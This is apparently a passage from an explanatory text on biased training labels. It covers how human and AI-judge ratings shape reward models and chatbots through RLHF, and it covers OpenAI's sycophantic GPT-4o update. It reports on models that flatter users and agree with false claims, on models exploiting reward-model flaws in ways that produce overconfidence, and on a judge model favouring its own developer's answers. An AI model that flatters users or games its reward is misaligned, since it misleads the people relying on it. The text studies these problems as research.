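When a better label already exists for every case, as it did in the hospital records, using that label is simpler than any of these corrections.

| Correction | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the size of the bias and subtract it | A measure of the unintended trait for every case, and an outside estimate of how it is related to the target | A wrong estimate can make the model worse than no correction |
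| Estimate the target from three or more measures | Measures whose errors are unrelated, preferably at least four | A shared halo passes for the target |
| Correct with a reference measure | The reference measure for a random sample, and measures of the suspected traits | The sample is too small, or the reference measure has the same bias |
| Model how the label arises | Reliable error rates from elsewhere | The priors decide the answer |
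| Calibrate against unaffected measures | Several measures that the bias cannot reach | The estimated bias is too large or too small |
| Put each group on its own scale | Group membership and several measures per person | Real differences between groups disappear |
| Remove group information from the inputs | Group membership for the training cases | Real differences between groups disappear |
| Redact cues | A list of the cues | The model finds subtler ones |
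| Average over edited versions | Edits that change only the unintended trait | Useful information disappears with the bias |
| Use a rubric | Experts who can say what should count, and a way to score each item | The biased label gives items the wrong weights, or the items themselves contain the unintended trait |

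## Ratings of language-model answers as training labels

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and these ratings have the same weakness as the firm's interview scores. Raters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, but they can see at once whether it is long, neatly laid out and confidently worded.

### From votes to a reward model

A rater usually sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This avoids one problem with marks out of 10, because a generous rater and a strict one can still make the same choice. Developers use the choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. It turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the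 probability that a rater chooses A:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability that a person chooses A is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points more, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a question would not change these probabilities.

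Suppose raters choose between answers as though each had a score r = 0.6T + 0.5U, where T is the quality of the answer and U is how confident it sounds, both in standard deviations. If two answers are equally good but one sounds two standard deviations more confident, raters will choose the confident one 73 per cent of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation better loses its whole advantage if it sounds 1.2 standard deviations less confident. A reward model that predicted these votes perfectly would give the same bonus for sounding confident.

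Real reward models may do worse than that, because tone is visible in the text but judging correctness can require knowledge the model lacks. The firm's model had the same difficulty with its weak written test.

### From the reward model to the language model

The language model then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

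average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r/β)

If β is 0.5 and one answer scores a point higher than another, training makes the first answer 7.4 times more likely relative to the second. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, most often with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), but this method still depends on the same labels.

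One way to define the target is whether an answer is correct and helps the person with what they are trying to do. The label records only which of two answers somebody picked after reading both. Researchers have found that the label also reflects length, formatting, confident tone and agreement with the user. Reward models can give extra points for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

### Finding what raters respond to

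Most studies of these traits start with a suspected trait, such as length, and test for it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead extracts the traits from the data.

1. They turn both answers into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference as 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
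2. A language model looks at five pairs with large values for a feature and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its values better than chance.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

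The first two steps identify a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways its paired answers differ, without using the votes. The third step uses the votes to find the *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which answer raters choose. If both answers in every pair sounded equally confident, no number of votes could show whether raters reward confidence.

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show how much this depends on where the answers come from. Both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend budget or luxury options.

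Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets. The table shows some of the results for five of them. (The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.)

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by visitors to a public website | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, choices by crdowdworkers for Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
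| Reddit, upvotes on comments | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Confidence raises ratings on Reddit and lowers them in PRISM, where many of the questions were about subjects such as abortion and religion. Jokes and informality also raise ratings in some datasets and lower them in others, so a developer who mixes datasets may be training on contradictory labels.

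In the sustainability result, raters seem to have marked down irrelevant material, since most of the questions had nothing to do with the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The ratings were right for the questions asked, but a reward model could learn from them to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who asked about it.

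These features leave out part of what a reward model can learn. On average they predicted votes with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features are also only correlated with votes, so raters may be reacting to something else that accompanies a feature. This matters for understanding the raters, but a reward model can learn the correlation either way.

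### Reversing a thousand labels

On LMArena, refusal was the feature with the largest effect. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for this feature. In these pairs, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that had not refused. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small reward model.

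The original reward model was right on 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test, where guessing would be right on about 25 per cent. After 1,000 swaps, it was right on 46.2 per cent. Its results on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers did not test a chatbot trained with it. But the improvement is large for such a small change, and it came from information that was not in the votes, namely the researchers' judgement that refusing was the right answer in those pairs. If the feature had also picked out needless refusals of harmless questions, swapping those labels would have taught the model to favour unhelpful answers.

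A public leaderboard also uses these votes to rank chatbots. When the labels were swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the leaderboard's rating scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of the time.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly ask one language model to choose between another's answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study three such judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each judged 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The researchers left out questions with an objectively correct answer.

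All three judges favoured answers built around concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced uncertainty, while people slightly preferred the latter. Claude and GPT-5.1 were about six percentage points less likely than people to choose an answer that fulfilled a harmful request. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Safety may explain part of that gap, because in about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer, one answer fulfilled an inappropriate request and the other did not.

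The judges agreed with people on roughly 70 per cent of the general pairs. On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with the upvotes only about 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. It preferred long, formal academic advice where Reddit users liked short, informal comments, and it marked down legal advice that pointed to outside resources. Neither the upvotes nor the judge's preferences can serve as a reference measure, because Reddit users reward wit and the judge may be rewarding the appearance of thoroughness.

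The method left much of what drives the judges' choices undescribed. Only 18 of the 32 features had a description that passed the check, and all 32 together predicted the choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for models trained directly on those choices.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

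OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

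OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and usage. That test used approval to check a model trained partly on approval, much as the firm might test its model on more interview scores. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

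OpenAI's account does not show how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the new reward.

### How much of the flattery comes from ratings?

Agreement is a difficult trait to measure because agreeing is often correct, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgements matched the majority of three human labellers 92 per cent of the time.

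They applied it to three sets of human choices. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the answer people chose agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Pairs | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

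The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The worrying exception is LMArena, where voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Even when votes are well judged, a reward model trained on a dataset where most users are right may learn to reward agreement with users who are wrong.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference training is the main source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models learned to imitate example answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. After that stage, their flattery scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only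 four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that the votes are not the only cause, but they may still contribute. In all three model families, the winning answers in the preference data scored higher than the losing ones on the researchers' internal measure of flattery. Many of the example answers also came from larger language models that had been through preference training, so ratings may already have influenced those answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

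How much a chatbot flatters also depends on the information it has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's question. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed 34 per cent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of the time with users who seemed open to it.

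### Picking the best of 100 answers

The firm uses its score to rank people who already exist, while a developer uses a reward model to change what the language model writes, so errors in the reward model's score do more harm.

In the simplest version, a language model writes 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the score has the same correlations as the firm's two-feature model, 0.91 with confident tone (U) and 0.48 with quality (T), and everything is normally distributed. The highest of 100 random scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer's expected gain in each trait is that number times the trait's correlation with the score:

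U: 2.51 × 0.91 = 2.3

T: 2.51 × 0.48 = 1.2

The last column shows the result of choosing by the best possible estimate of quality from the same two features.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in confident tone | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.29 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 1.90 |

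Treating the score as quality would overestimate the gain in quality by 0.8 standard deviations with 10 answers and by 1.7 with 1,000. RLHF has a similar effect. Under the formula with exp(r/β), each trait's average rises by its covariance with the score divided by β, or 0.68/β for tone and 0.36/β for quality. With β at 0.3, the gains are 2.3 and 1.2 again. Halving β would double both gains and the difference between them.

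*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The example is a mild case, because quality keeps rising, only more slowly than the score suggests. It rises partly because confidence and quality had a correlation of 0.3 in the original collection of answers. But training can produce answers unlike any in that collection. Suppose the model learns to sound 2.3 standard deviations more confident by deleting caveats, and each standard deviation of added confidence lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Quality would then fall by almost half a standard deviation, while the score would rise by about 1.8 standard deviations.

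Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a gap of this kind grew during training. They asked Claude Opus, without mentioning flattery, to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions still rewarded flattery, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that followed these instructions, and others with a judge told to reward the opposite.

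| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. But the gap kept widening throughout training.

### Correcting for length and style

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to votes, with one strength for each chatbot. To correct for style, they add the differences between the two answers:

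P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m(A) − m(B) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)))

Here m is a chatbot's strength, each d is a difference in a feature such as length or the amount of bold text, and each g is the weight that best fits the votes. The style-corrected ranking uses only m. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena.ai, the leaderboard behind the LMArena votes, has shown this ranking by default since May 2025.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to 137,293 votes on a leaderboard run by the French government. In their fullest model, which used 127,092 of the votes, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of winning. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with that much more bold text would win 52.6 per cent of the time. The odds were 8 per cent higher with extra length and 17 per cent higher with a more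 varied vocabulary.

Small effects can still change a ranking when scores are close. Correcting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th, and the full correction moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places. But the corrected rankings did not clearly match outside tests of ability better than the original ones, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

A correction like this can go too far, just as equalising the scores of confident and reserved applicants would remove a real difference in competence. Long answers may win partly because they are more complete, and we can't tell from the votes how much of the weight on length comes from completeness. The weights also vary between groups of voters. *RSI Arena* reports a weight on length of 0.17 in one stage of its voting and 0.39 in another, compared with 0.25 in Arena.ai's 2024 figures.

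Correcting a reward model is riskier, because the model being trained will exploit any flaws that remain. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty for each extra 100 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice results did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a different kind of overcorrection, in which reward models trained on data designed to remove a preference for long answers gave higher scores to short wrong answers than to correct ones.

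Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a collection can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved to another trait, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The trained language model will write different answers, and the new bias may appear only in those. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two language models with the corrected reward model, then checking their answers for correctness, length, confidence and flattery. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias.

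### When style is part of what people want

Some of these traits may be ones the developer wants. Someone who asks for a packing list wants a list, and bold headings help readers find the right paragraph. If a developer wants answers that people enjoy reading, formatting is part of what the ratings are meant to measure.

That is a good reason not to subtract every stylistic effect, but it doesn't justify keeping them all. A reader can want bold text and also wrongly take it as a sign of accuracy. More evidence about the same raters would help separate the preference from the mistake.

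| Test | Result if style is a preference | Result if it causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same facts with and without formatting, and ask separately about accuracy and ease of reading | Only the rating for ease of reading rises | The accuracy rating rises too |
| Tell raters which claims are false, then let them choose again | They keep their choice | They switch |
| Ask again after people have acted on the answer | They are still satisfied | They regret relying on it |

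The votes alone can't provide this evidence. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from LMArena votes that went against the longer or more heavily formatted answer. The test can show that a reward model gives style more weight than voters do, but it counts the vote as correct, so it would not detect a mistake that most voters make. In the French data, bold text mattered less in longer conversations. This may be because people who read more rely less on appearance, or because the users who chose to continue had different tastes or questions.

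In Community Alignment, raters differed most over whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. This looks more like a difference in taste than an error, and a developer can accommodate it without deciding who is right. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of each rater's conversations to adjust the weight on this feature for that rater, and predicted the rater's remaining choices slightly better.

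Some users may want answers that agree with their false claims. If the target includes correctness, a vote for such an answer is a wrong label, even if the voter would make the same choice again. For questions with checkable answers, the developer can use experts or reliable sources to determine which answers are correct, and use votes only to choose between those.
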